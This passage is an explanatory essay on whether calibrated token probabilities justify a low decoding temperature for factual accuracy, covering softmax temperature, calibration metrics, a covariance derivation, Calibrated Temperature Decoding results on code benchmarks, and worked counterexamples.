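# Does token probability calibration justify a choice of decoding temperature for factual accuracy?

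## Temperature, token probabilities and calibration explained

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Temperature is a number that controls how random this draw is. Many services let the user set it, and common advice is to set it low when facts matter, because high-probability tokens are thought likely to be correct.

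Using token probabilities to justify a decoding temperature depends on calibration, the match between probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. It is less obvious what a language model's probabilities are probabilities of, and much of the disagreement about temperature results from this ambiguity.

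### From logits to a sampled token

The raw output of the network is a list of real numbers, the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit z_i and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The decoding temperature T enters just before this, as a divisor of every logit. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a mathematical study of the method, show that one may equally start from the finished probabilities p_i, raise each to the power 1/T and rescale:

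p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose a prompt ends "The capital of Australia is", and suppose for simplicity that the vocabulary holds only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.79 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sydney | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Other positive temperatures change the probabilities but keep the tokens in the same order. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. Canberra is twice as probable as Sydney at T = 1, four times as probable at 0.5, and about a thousand times as probable at 0.1. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 (barring an exact tie), and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token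 at every step. As T increases without limit, all tokens approach the same probability and the output becomes random.

The calculation does not depend on which token is correct. If the labels in the first two rows were swapped, so that Sydney had 0.60 and Canberra 0.30, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would lower the chance of a correct answer from 30 per cent to about 20 per cent.

The formula acts on each token separately, given the tokens already drawn, so the behaviour shown in the table may not hold for text longer than one token. This differs from applying the formula once to the probabilities of whole answers, which would require an infeasible sum over every possible sequence. Mattei and Loureiro call the usual shortcut "myopic", a term they take from earlier work, and give a two-token example of the problem. The first token is almost a coin flip (0.51 against 0.49). If the slightly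 likelier token is drawn, the second token is also almost a coin flip; if the other is drawn, the second is nearly certain. Lowering the temperature sends more runs into the uncertain branch, and over part of the range this makes the two-token text as a whole slightly *more* random. The example is a toy, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much the effect matters in real models.

### Two uses of the word temperature

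Statisticians also use the formula for sampling temperature to correct probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. Mattei and Loureiro trace this use to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used such a parameter to test whether a two-way classifier's probabilities were calibrated.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised the method in machine learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They took networks already trained to classify images and documents, set aside some labelled examples, and searched for the single value of T that minimised the average of −log(probability of the correct label) on those examples. For a 110-layer network that sorts small images into 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Adjusting T changed the reported confidence but not the predicted classes, because the most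 probable class stays the same.

A fitted temperature of this kind is estimated from data, whereas users usually adjust a decoding temperature by hand until the text looks right. The same system can use both, for example by sampling text at T = 0.2 and reporting confidences computed at T = 1.5.

Classifiers are commonly overconfident, so the temperature that calibrates them is typically above 1 (Dabah and Tirer, 2024, *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*), whereas the advice for factual work is to sample below 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the fitted temperature goes to 0 only when the classifier made no mistakes on the labelled examples, and they add that the realistic cause of such a result is too small a set of examples. Showing that a temperature calibrates the model therefore does not by itself justify sampling at that temperature.

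### What calibration means for a language model

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single prediction. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. But if ten answers each have a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, the set is perfectly calibrated. This example comes from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which catalogues 82 ways to measure calibration. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore needs to specify the set of questions. The same model may be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on competition mathematics.

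A language model's calibration depends on what counts as a prediction. Next-token calibration treats each token's probability as a prediction. A model is next-token calibrated if, among all the cases in a body of text where it gave some token a probability of 0.3, that token came next 30 per cent of the time, and the other probability levels match in the same way. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures essentially this. It pools all tokens together because most are too rare to check individually. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30 per cent of the vocabulary never occurred and another 41 per cent occurred ten times or fewer.

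Calibration here compares the model's probabilities with text, which can be wrong. If three in ten of the relevant sentences wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, a calibrated model gives Sydney a probability of 0.3, which correctly estimates how often people write it.

Answer-level calibration compares a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer with how often that meaning matches a reference answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, Apple, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are different token strings with the same meaning. The token probabilities do not directly show how sure the model is of that meaning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning (using a second language model for most non-mathematical answers), and take the largest group's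 share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated at the answer level if the largest group is correct for 70 per cent of the questions with a confidence of 0.7. Token-level and answer-level calibration are close to each other in multiple-choice tests, where a single letter is the entire answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues draw their 50 samples at T = 1. With greedy decoding, all 50 would agree, so the confidence would be 1 on every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. Single tokens have the same problem. If the top token's probability at T = 1 matches how often it is correct, any lower temperature raises that probability without changing which token is top or how often it is correct, so the sampling probabilities become overconfident. An argument from calibration to low temperature therefore has to be about the probabilities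 before the temperature is lowered.

Confidence calibration checks only the candidate with the highest probability, while full calibration checks the whole list. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines full calibration as requiring that, among all cases with the same list of predicted probabilities, the outcomes occur in exactly those proportions. For example, a model might give options A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on each of 100 questions. If A is correct 60 times, the model is confidence-calibrated, even if B is correct 10 times and C 30 times. Full calibration also requires B to be correct 30 times and C 10 times.

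Sampling at a temperature above 0 draws from the entire list, so the lower entries matter. Lane adds that they can matter for safety, where an unlikely outcome may be the one with severe consequences. Yet researchers seldom test full calibration because it takes so many examples. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, give this as the reason much earlier work settled for weaker versions. Liu and colleagues call their pooled token measure "full calibration", but it is weaker than the property just defined, since an error on one token can cancel an opposite error on another token with the same predicted probability.

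### How to read the measurements

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin. With perfect calibration, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin of four answers can look as important as one of four thousand. Nakkiran and colleagues largely fix this by adding a histogram of the confidences along the bottom.

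The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the absolute difference between the share correct and the mean confidence; then average over the bins, weighting each by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

A value of zero means perfect calibration. The value depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and because it is computed from absolute differences, it doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

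In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) check their ECE results with the Brier score, which needs no bins. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The score rewards both calibration and confidences that differ between right and wrong answers.

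The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that second quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

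Three invented models show how far these measures can come apart. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets the same 70 right.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9 on fifty answers (45 right), 0.5 on the other fifty (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Model B: 0.7 on all hundred | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Model C: 0.99 on A's first fifty, 0.9 on the rest | 0.245 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

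Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help find the 30 errors. Model C is badly overconfident, but its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as Model A's. A simple correction, reading 0.99 as 0.9 and 0.9 as 0.5, would make C's probabilities match A's.

Accuracy is the same in all three, and in real networks a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. The 110-layer image classifier of Guo and colleagues was more accurate than a small five-layer network of a much older design, but its ECE was 16.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for the smaller network.

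The AUROC compares answers to different questions, whereas temperature shifts probability between candidate answers to the same question. A good AUROC over a hundred questions therefore does not establish that Canberra outranks Sydney when the question is Australia's capital. The relevant property is within-question ranking, which is whether the more probable answers to a given question are more likely to be correct.

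### Factual accuracy and the question at issue

Factual accuracy has two common meanings. For short questions with a reference answer, it is the share of questions answered correctly. Longer text has no single correct answer, so evaluators split it into claims and calculate the share that are false. A response with fewer claims can score better on this second measure.

When answers are sampled, measured accuracy also depends on whether a single draw or the most common answer among many is scored. In the Canberra example, a single draw at T = 1 is correct 60 per cent of the time, while the most common answer among 50 draws is almost always correct. Nakkiran and colleagues score the most common answer, so their figures do not measure the accuracy a user gets by asking once.

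Consistency between runs is a separate matter. It measures whether the same question gets the same answer again, and a lower temperature generally raises it. If a model's top token is Sydney and the correct answer is something else, greedy decoding will produce Sydney every time, with perfect consistency and zero accuracy on that question. Steady answers after lowering the temperature therefore don't show that the answers are correct.

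Views differ on whether good calibration of a model's token probabilities is a reason to choose a low decoding temperature for factual accuracy. One view is that it is, because a calibrated probability is the chance of being correct, and a low temperature more often picks the candidate with the highest chance. A second is that calibration is irrelevant, because temperature never reorders the candidates, and whether favouring the top one helps depends only on their order. A third is that a single answer discards useful information at any temperature, so it is better to draw several answers and compare them.

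## The case that calibrated probabilities justify a low temperature

Developers of language models commonly advise a low temperature when accuracy matters. OpenAI's API prompting guide recommends a temperature of 0 for most factual uses, such as data extraction and "truthful Q&A". According to Mistral AI's documentation page *Temperature*, lower values make the model "predict the more likely responses, focusing on accuracy", and very low values suit mathematics, classification, reasoning and healthcare. Anthropic's API reference has suggested values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks.

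These documents give almost no argument for their advice, and OpenAI also cautions that temperature is not the same as "truthfulness". In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) observe that prompting guides rarely cite sources or evidence for the temperatures they suggest. Renze and Guven also recommend a temperature of 0 for problem-solving, but they do so because it makes results reproducible, not because they found it more accurate.

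Calibration could supply the missing argument for a low temperature, because lowering the temperature makes a calibrated model choose the answer it rates most likely to be correct more often. A short derivation makes this exact in a simple case.

### The covariance formula

Suppose a question has a fixed list of possible answers, each a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. Let p_i be the model's probability for answer i at T = 1. On any one question, answer i is either correct or incorrect, so we define the chance that it is correct, c_i, over all the questions on which the model gives the same list of probabilities. c_i is the share of those questions on which answer i is correct.

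The algebra is simpler with b = 1/T, which rises as the temperature falls. The sampling probabilities and the expected accuracy of a single draw are then:

q_i = p_i^b / Σ_j p_j^b

A(b) = Σ_i q_i c_i

If b rises slightly, each q_i changes at the rate q_i · (log p_i − m), where m is the average of log p weighted by the current sampling probabilities. Answers with an above-average log-probability become more frequent and the others become rarer. Multiplying each change by c_i and adding up gives the change in accuracy:

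dA/db = Σ_i q_i c_i (log p_i − m) = Cov_q(log p, c)

The covariance is positive if answers with higher log-probability tend to be correct more often, when each answer is weighted by its probability of being sampled at the current temperature. Lowering the temperature raises accuracy if the covariance is positive and reduces it if the covariance is negative. Logits can replace log p in the formula because the two differ only by a constant on a given question.

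Nothing so far assumes calibration. Full calibration adds that c_i = p_i for every answer on the list, and the covariance becomes a sum over pairs of answers:

Cov_q(log p, p) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j q_i q_j (log p_i − log p_j)(p_i − p_j)

The logarithm increases with p, so the two brackets always have the same sign and no term is negative. So under full calibration, cooling never lowers expected accuracy, and it raises accuracy unless the model gives all the answers the same probability.

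Suppose the model is fully calibrated in the earlier example, where options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 it picks A 60 per cent of the time and is right 60 per cent of those times. The same calculation applies to B and C, so its expected accuracy is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Always picking A would be right 60 per cent of the time.

| Temperature | Chance of drawing A, B, C | Expected accuracy | Gain per unit of b |
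|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last column is the covariance, which shrinks as the temperature falls because nearly all the draws become the same. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.2 achieves most of the available improvement.

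Lowering the temperature of a fully calibrated model never lowers its expected accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on the probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the more likely one has probability p. Moving from T = 1 to greedy decoding then raises accuracy by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This gain peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when p = 0.75, and is zero when p = 0.5. It is also small when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. At p = 0.98 it is about 2 points, because sampling at T = 1 already picks the top answer nearly every time.

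The guarantee requires full calibration. Confidence calibration determines c only for the top answer, so the model may still rank the lower answers in the wrong order, in which case the covariance can be negative over part of the temperature range.

### The tilted-temperature theorem

For a single answer from a fully calibrated model, the lowest available temperature is always best under the formula, so the formula gives no reason to choose 0.3 or 0.7. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) derives a specific temperature by also requiring diversity. It applies this to code generation, where a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, passes or fails each finished program. Researchers usually score this task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes. If a single sample passes with probability u, then pass@k = 1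 − (1 − u)^k. For example, a model with u = 0.2 has a pass@5 of about 0.67.

Papagiannis and colleagues look for the sampling distribution q with the highest pass@k. With no constraints, the solution is to put all the probability on whichever program scores best. They reject this solution because it eliminates diversity, fails to generalise and exploits any flaws in the verifier. They therefore impose two constraints:

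- An entropy floor: the average entropy per token must be at least β. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if the sampler always produces the same token and highest if all tokens are equally likely.
- A cross-entropy ceiling: the average of −log p over the sampled tokens must be at most γ. This keeps the output plausible according to the original model.

They prove that the best sampler under these constraints has the form

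q(w) ∝ (p(w) · exp(η V(w)))^(1/T)

where w is a candidate token and the two constraints together determine T and η. V is what they call the verifier potential, a score for how promising the possible continuations are after that token. The factor containing V "tilts" the distribution towards tokens that tend to lead to passing programs.

Plain temperature sampling, without the tilt, also solves a simpler problem. Sima, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling*, maximise the entropy of the output under a single cross-entropy budget. When all the model's distributions are known in advance, the solution is temperature sampling, with 1/T as the multiplier on the budget. The problem doesn't include correctness, so the result is a reason to use temperature to trade diversity against plausibility, but not to set it low for factual accuracy.

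In practice nobody knows V, and Papagiannis and colleagues use calibration to avoid having to estimate it. For a complete output w, let U(w) be the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let ℓ(w) be the mean log-probability of its tokens. They call a model (s, ε)-calibrated if

U(w) = s · ℓ(w) + d + r(w), with |r(w)| ≤ ε for every output

Here s is a nonnegative slope, d is a constant and r is a residual. Success is approximately a linear function of mean log-probability.

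Suppose the fit is perfect, so that ε = 0, and s is positive. The average success of any sampler is then d minus s times its cross-entropy, so maximising success means minimising cross-entropy. Among all distributions that meet the entropy floor, the one with the lowest cross-entropy is proportional to p(w)^a, with a chosen so that the entropy is exactly β. The temperature is 1/a, and the verifier potential is no longer needed. This temperature applies to whole outputs, and ordinary token-by-token sampling only approximates it.

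The slope s does not appear in this solution, so a model with s = 0.01 and one with s = 0.5 get the same temperature if they have the same token probabilities and entropy floor. If s = 0, every permitted sampler does equally well. Papagiannis and colleagues state that only the sign of s affects the policy and that the entropy floor sets the temperature.

The three-option question shows how much the optimal temperature depends on the entropy floor, even when the model and its calibration stay the same. Entropy over the three options, in nats (natural-logarithm units), is 0.90 at T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.14 at T = 0.2. If success were linear in log-probability, each of these temperatures would be optimal when the floor equals the entropy at that temperature.

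The choice of floor depends largely on how much one values diversity. In the theory, a higher floor always lowers success, so pass@k alone gives no reason to raise it. Papagiannis and colleagues choose the floor that maximises pass@k minus a penalty for low diversity. They describe the penalty as a modelling choice and set its strength by measuring pass@k on validation problems. Under this rule, the best temperature rises with the number of samples, but only once pass@k exceeds about 63 per cent; below that it can fall. As a simpler alternative, they suggest any schedule that starts at the model's own entropy and rises. That entropy corresponds to T = 1, so the temperature would never be below 1.

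### Calibrated Temperature Decoding

Papagiannis and colleagues turn the theorem into a procedure called Calibrated Temperature Decoding (CTD). The first stage checks whether log-probability predicts success. The user samples outputs from the model on a set of calibration problems, runs the verifier on each output, and fits a line to the pass/fail results as a function of mean log-probability. The slope must be positive with statistical confidence, and the residuals must be small. Because the fit pools all the problems, the slope may be positive partly because easy problems have both higher probabilities and more passes.

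The second stage finds the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the calibration problems equals the chosen floor. If the check succeeds, CTD samples at that temperature, which takes no more compute than ordinary sampling. Otherwise the user switches to a decoder that takes the verifier into account. The fitted line is used only to certify that temperature sampling is appropriate and does not affect the temperature.

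The residual condition is hard to meet when verdicts are pass or fail. If two programs have the same mean log-probability but only one passes, any fitted line misses at least one verdict by 0.5 or more, so ε is at least 0.5. The theorem for imperfect fits bounds the loss in single-sample success by 2ε, which is then at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The practical check is slightly more lenient because it uses the 95th percentile of the residuals instead of the maximum. Still, if half the samples pass and that percentile is 0.5, the check estimates a possible loss in pass@5 of about 25, although pass@5 cannot exceed 1. Papagiannis and colleagues report no fitted slopes or residuals, so it is unclear whether any model they tested met the conditions.

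They ran the tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming problems, with three small open models. For each model and benchmark, they evaluated every method on the same 64 held-out problems. The main baseline was a fixed temperature, chosen by searching between 0.2 and 0.8 for the best pass@5. They also tested TMAD-Gated, a decoder that keeps a version of the tilt. Where the model is uncertain, or at structurally important points in the code, the decoder favours tokens that a small trained network estimates will lead to a passing program.

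| Pass@5, per cent (mean ± standard deviation over runs) | Tuned fixed temperature | CTD | TMAD-Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 46.2 ± 5.8 | 45.1 ± 5.5 | 47.6 ± 4.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.4 ± 4.5 | 50.6 ± 7.6 | 55.4 ± 7.5 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama-7B | 23.3 ± 4.2 | 22.5 ± 3.1 | 25.2 ± 4.8 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 38.2 ± 1.4 | 54.5 ± 0.6 |
| MBPP, Qwen3-4B-Base | 61.6 ± 0.6 | 59.7 ± 2.5 | 66.3 ± 1.9 |
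| MBPP, CodeLlama-7B | 26.0 ± 2.1 | 27.3 ± 0.5 | 30.3 ± 1.7 |

CTD scored slightly below the tuned temperature in four of the six rows and slightly above it in the other two. The largest gap, 3.8 points, is well within the variation between runs. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that CTD should match a well-tuned temperature but not beat it when the model is calibrated.

The match is weak evidence that the models were calibrated in this sense, because CTD would also match the tuned temperature if temperature hardly mattered in this range. Papagiannis and colleagues come close to making this point themselves. For pass/fail verdicts, they show that the effect of temperature on success depends on the difference in average log-probability between passing and failing outputs. This is the covariance formula in another form:

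Cov(log p, U) = u(1 − u) × (mean log p of passes − mean log p of failures)

In the three-option example at T = 1, correct draws have an average log-probability 0.39 higher than wrong ones, and 0.46 × 0.54 × 0.39 gives the 0.10 in the table. The slope that CTD estimates is this difference in average log-probability, suitably rescaled. A slope near zero means a small change in temperature has little effect on success, and Papagiannis and colleagues say this is consistent with the flat CTD curves they observed on both benchmarks.

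TMAD-Gated's results also count somewhat against the calibration assumption. If log-probability fully explained success, a separate estimate of success would add nothing. Yet TMAD-Gated beat the tuned temperature on MBPP by 4 to 18 points, even though its trained network was only modestly able to separate passing from failing attempts (average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.65). Some of the gain may come from other differences, such as TMAD-Gated's use of a temperature of 0.4 wherever the model is confident and the position is not structurally important. Still, the gains suggest that the probabilities lacked useful information about correctness.

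### What the argument can and cannot establish

The theorem's (s, ε)-calibration requires success to be linear in log-probability, whereas ordinary calibration requires the probabilities themselves to match the success rates. Neither implies the other. In the three-option example, the model is fully calibrated in the ordinary sense, but success falls by 0.43 for each unit drop in log-probability between A and B and by only 0.18 between B and C. A model could also satisfy the linear condition with badly wrong probabilities, since s and d can take whatever values fit the data. For example, it could give its outputs probabilities near 0.99 and be right on only 30 per cent of them.

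Under ordinary full calibration, a single-token answer's chance of being correct is p itself. If the sampler must meet an entropy floor, the method that Papagiannis and colleagues use at each step of their proof gives optimal probabilities proportional to exp(p/τ), where the floor determines τ. In general, no temperature setting produces that distribution from p. Full calibration therefore supports lowering the temperature when accuracy is the only aim, but it does not make temperature sampling the best way to combine accuracy with diversity.

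The experiments also differ from factual question answering. A program that fails its tests can be discarded, and pass@5 gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. Someone who asks a model for a drug dosage usually gets one answer and has no verifier to check it. The reported scores are all for 5, 10 or 15 samples, so they do not show whether a lower temperature made a single answer more accurate.

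When there is a single answer, there is little reason to keep an entropy floor. As the floor approaches zero, the optimal exponent a increases without limit, the temperature approaches 0, and the sampler converges on the most probable output. The covariance formula leads to the same conclusion. If more probable answers are more often correct, the argument favours a temperature of 0.5 over 1, 0.2 over 0.5, and greedy decoding over all three. It therefore supports lowering the temperature but doesn't identify a value at which to stop.

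Any temperature above 0 has to be justified by a requirement other than accuracy. For example, Mistral AI advises keeping the temperature of a mathematics chat assistant very low but above zero, so that the assistant does not repeat itself and users can regenerate a response in slightly different words. This is an informal entropy floor meant to provide variety.

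## The case that the ranking of answers matters and calibration does not

The covariance formula contains no term for calibration. For cooling to improve accuracy, answers with higher probability need only tend to be correct more often, which can be true even when the model's probabilities are far too high or far too low. If the model ranks all the answers correctly, so that a more probable answer is always correct at least as often as a less probable one, the covariance cannot be negative at any temperature and cooling never reduces accuracy. Greedy decoding is the best choice whenever the top answer is the one most often correct, even if the model ranks the rest in the wrong order. On this view, the choice of temperature should depend on how well the model ranks answers, not on its calibration.

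### The top answer is the same at every temperature

Temperature does not change the order of the tokens, so greedy decoding produces the same text at temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 10. Greedy accuracy therefore does not measure calibration. For example, a model is calibrated if it gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and is right at exactly those rates. Multiplying its logits by 5 raises the top probability to 0.97 and makes the model overconfident by 37 points, but greedy decoding is still right 60 per cent of the time.

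Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature is the only linear correction with this property. A linear correction replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a list of constants. Guo and colleagues proposed this more flexible method, matrix scaling, in the same 2017 paper as temperature scaling. If a linear correction keeps the top answer for every possible list of logits, it must have the form

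new logit of answer i = β z_i + (α · z + γ), with β > 0

The part in brackets is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the softmax. Only the multiplication by β remains, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/β.

The proof applies the correction to lists of logits that contain ties. If all the logits are zero, every answer ties for first place, so the corrected logits must tie too, and the entries of b must all be equal. With three or more answers, lists with ones in two or three places and zeros elsewhere force the off-diagonal entries within each column of W to be equal. A list of all ones then forces each diagonal entry to exceed the other entries in its column by the same amount β. Finally, a list with a single one forces β to be positive.

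Any other linear correction changes the top answer for some inputs. In the example of Australia's capital, Canberra has a logit of 1.79 and Sydney 1.10, so adding 1 to Sydney's logit puts Sydney first. Such a correction could repair a ranking if a model's logits for some answers were systematically too low, but it could also spoil a good ranking, whereas changing the temperature leaves the ranking unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro add that more flexible corrections can also preserve the top answer, but only if they are nonlinear.

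The result applies to tokens, or to a fixed list of options, but not to meanings. A model can rank the correct meaning first at T = 1 and a wrong one first at a lower temperature. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Lyon" (probability 0.4), "Paris" (0.3) or "It's Paris" (0.3), and that each answer starts with a different token, which fully determines the rest. At T = 1, the two Paris answers together lead Lyon by 0.6 to 0.4. At T = 0.5 their share falls to 0.53, and at T = 0.3 Lyon leads with 0.57. Greedy decoding always produces Lyon.

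### Three worked examples

In each example below, the model gives the same list of probabilities on many questions, and each question has exactly one correct answer. An answer's true rate is the share of those questions on which it is correct. The last four columns give the expected accuracy of a single draw.

| Example | Probabilities at T = 1 | True rates | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
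| (a) | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (b) | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| (c) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Example (a) shows that calibration is not necessary. The model is overconfident by 30 points in its top answer, but it ranks all three answers correctly. Lowering the temperature therefore steadily raises accuracy, up to 0.60 with greedy decoding, which is the highest accuracy possible when choosing among these answers. The overconfidence even helps when sampling at T = 1, where a calibrated model with the same ranking would score 0.46 because it would pick the weaker answers more often.

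Example (b) shows that confidence calibration is not sufficient. The top answer has a probability of 0.40 and is correct 40 per cent of the time, so the model would lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram of top answers. But the second answer is correct more often. Lowering the temperature at first takes probability mostly from the third answer, which is never correct, and accuracy peaks at about 0.49 near T = 0.13. Below that, lowering it further mainly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, and accuracy falls back to 0.40. Always choosing the second answer would score 0.60, which no temperature can achieve.

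This failure can happen only when the top answer has less than half of the probability. If the top answer had a probability of 0.55 and were correct 55 per cent of the time, the other answers together could be correct at most 45 per cent of the time, so greedy decoding would be the best choice.

In example (c), each reduction in temperature lowers accuracy. A widespread misconception could produce a list like this, with a popular wrong answer much more probable than the right one. Greedy decoding is right only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for sampling at T = 1. Higher temperatures improve accuracy further, but only towards the 50 per cent of a coin toss, because the wrong answer remains more probable at every temperature.

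These lists are invented, so they show what can happen, but not how often. A calibration score alone cannot separate the harmless case from the harmful ones. The usual score measures the gap between the top answer's confidence and its accuracy. Model (b) is perfect by this measure and model (a) is poor, yet greedy decoding is the best choice for (a) and a bad one for (b).

### Decoding at the fitted temperature

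A common mistake is to decode at the temperature fitted to calibrate the model. In example (a), the model is overconfident, so a higher temperature improves its calibration. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12, much closer to the true rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but sampling at that temperature lowers accuracy from 0.56 to 0.48. The fitted temperature, about 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.22 and 0.16 and lowers accuracy further, to 0.45.

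Calibrating a model and sampling a correct answer call for different distributions. The fitting procedure heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to an answer that turns out to be correct, so it favours spreading probability over the answers in proportion to their chances of being correct. The expected accuracy of a single sampled answer is the average of those chances, weighted by the probability of sampling each answer, so it is highest when all the probability is on the answer most likely to be correct. For example, a model that is already fully calibrated has a fitted temperature of 1. Using that temperature for decoding would mean giving up whatever accuracy a lower one could add.

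Example (c) is a partial exception, where the rule helps only because the ranking is wrong. No positive temperature can move the second answer ahead of the first, so the fitting procedure raises the temperature without limit, and the probabilities of both answers approach 0.5. Decoding that way would raise accuracy from 0.38 to 0.50.

The method's history explains some of the confusion. Guo and colleagues fitted temperatures to classifiers, and researchers have since applied the method to language models, which, unlike classifiers, draw their answers at random. Mattei and Loureiro describe two examples from 2024, *Thermometer* by Shen and colleagues and a method by Xie and colleagues that adapts the temperature, as responses to the loss of calibration that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning can cause. A temperature fitted this way should be used to calculate the reported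 confidence. In example (a), a system could answer greedily and report a confidence of 0.62 instead of 0.90. This would be close to its real accuracy of 0.60, and the correction would matter if the system had to decide whether to answer at all.

Unlike temperature, further training can change the ranking. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. On types of distribution the models had not seen in training, the mismatch between their samples and the requested distribution fell by a median factor of two to four. But their accuracy on standard tests, measured with greedy decoding, sometimes fell too, especially in arithmetic. Calibration here means matching a requested distribution, not being correct, so the experiment is only loosely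 relevant to factual questions. But it shows that training can improve a model's probabilities in one sense while making its top answers worse.

### Why a calibrated generator must make errors

There is also a theoretical reason not to equate calibration with accuracy. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions a calibrated model has to produce false statements at a predictable rate. They consider a model that generates statements without any prompt, after training on n documents. The statements of interest are arbitrary ones, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their simplest result rests on these assumptions:

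- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each contains at most one such statement, and all the statements are true.
- Among all plausible statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every statement that the model has not seen is equally likely to be true, and the unseen statements also have the same expected frequency.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, among the statements it generates with probability z, the average probability of encountering them in real text is also z. Calibration in this sense concerns how often people write a statement, not how often an answer to a question is correct. Different wordings of one statement count together. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition by meaning because a model can be calibrated at the token level and still write very poor text, as old trigram models do. These models predict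 each word from the previous two and are naturally calibrated on tokens, but they mostly generate gibberish.

With probability of at least 99 per cent, the share of generated statements that are false is at least

(number of facts seen exactly once) / n − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures, from 0 to 1, how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. If 200,000 of a million training documents each state a fact that appears nowhere else, the first term is 0.2 and the last is 0.007. If false statements also far outnumber true ones, at least 19 per cent of the statements a perfectly calibrated model produces must be false.

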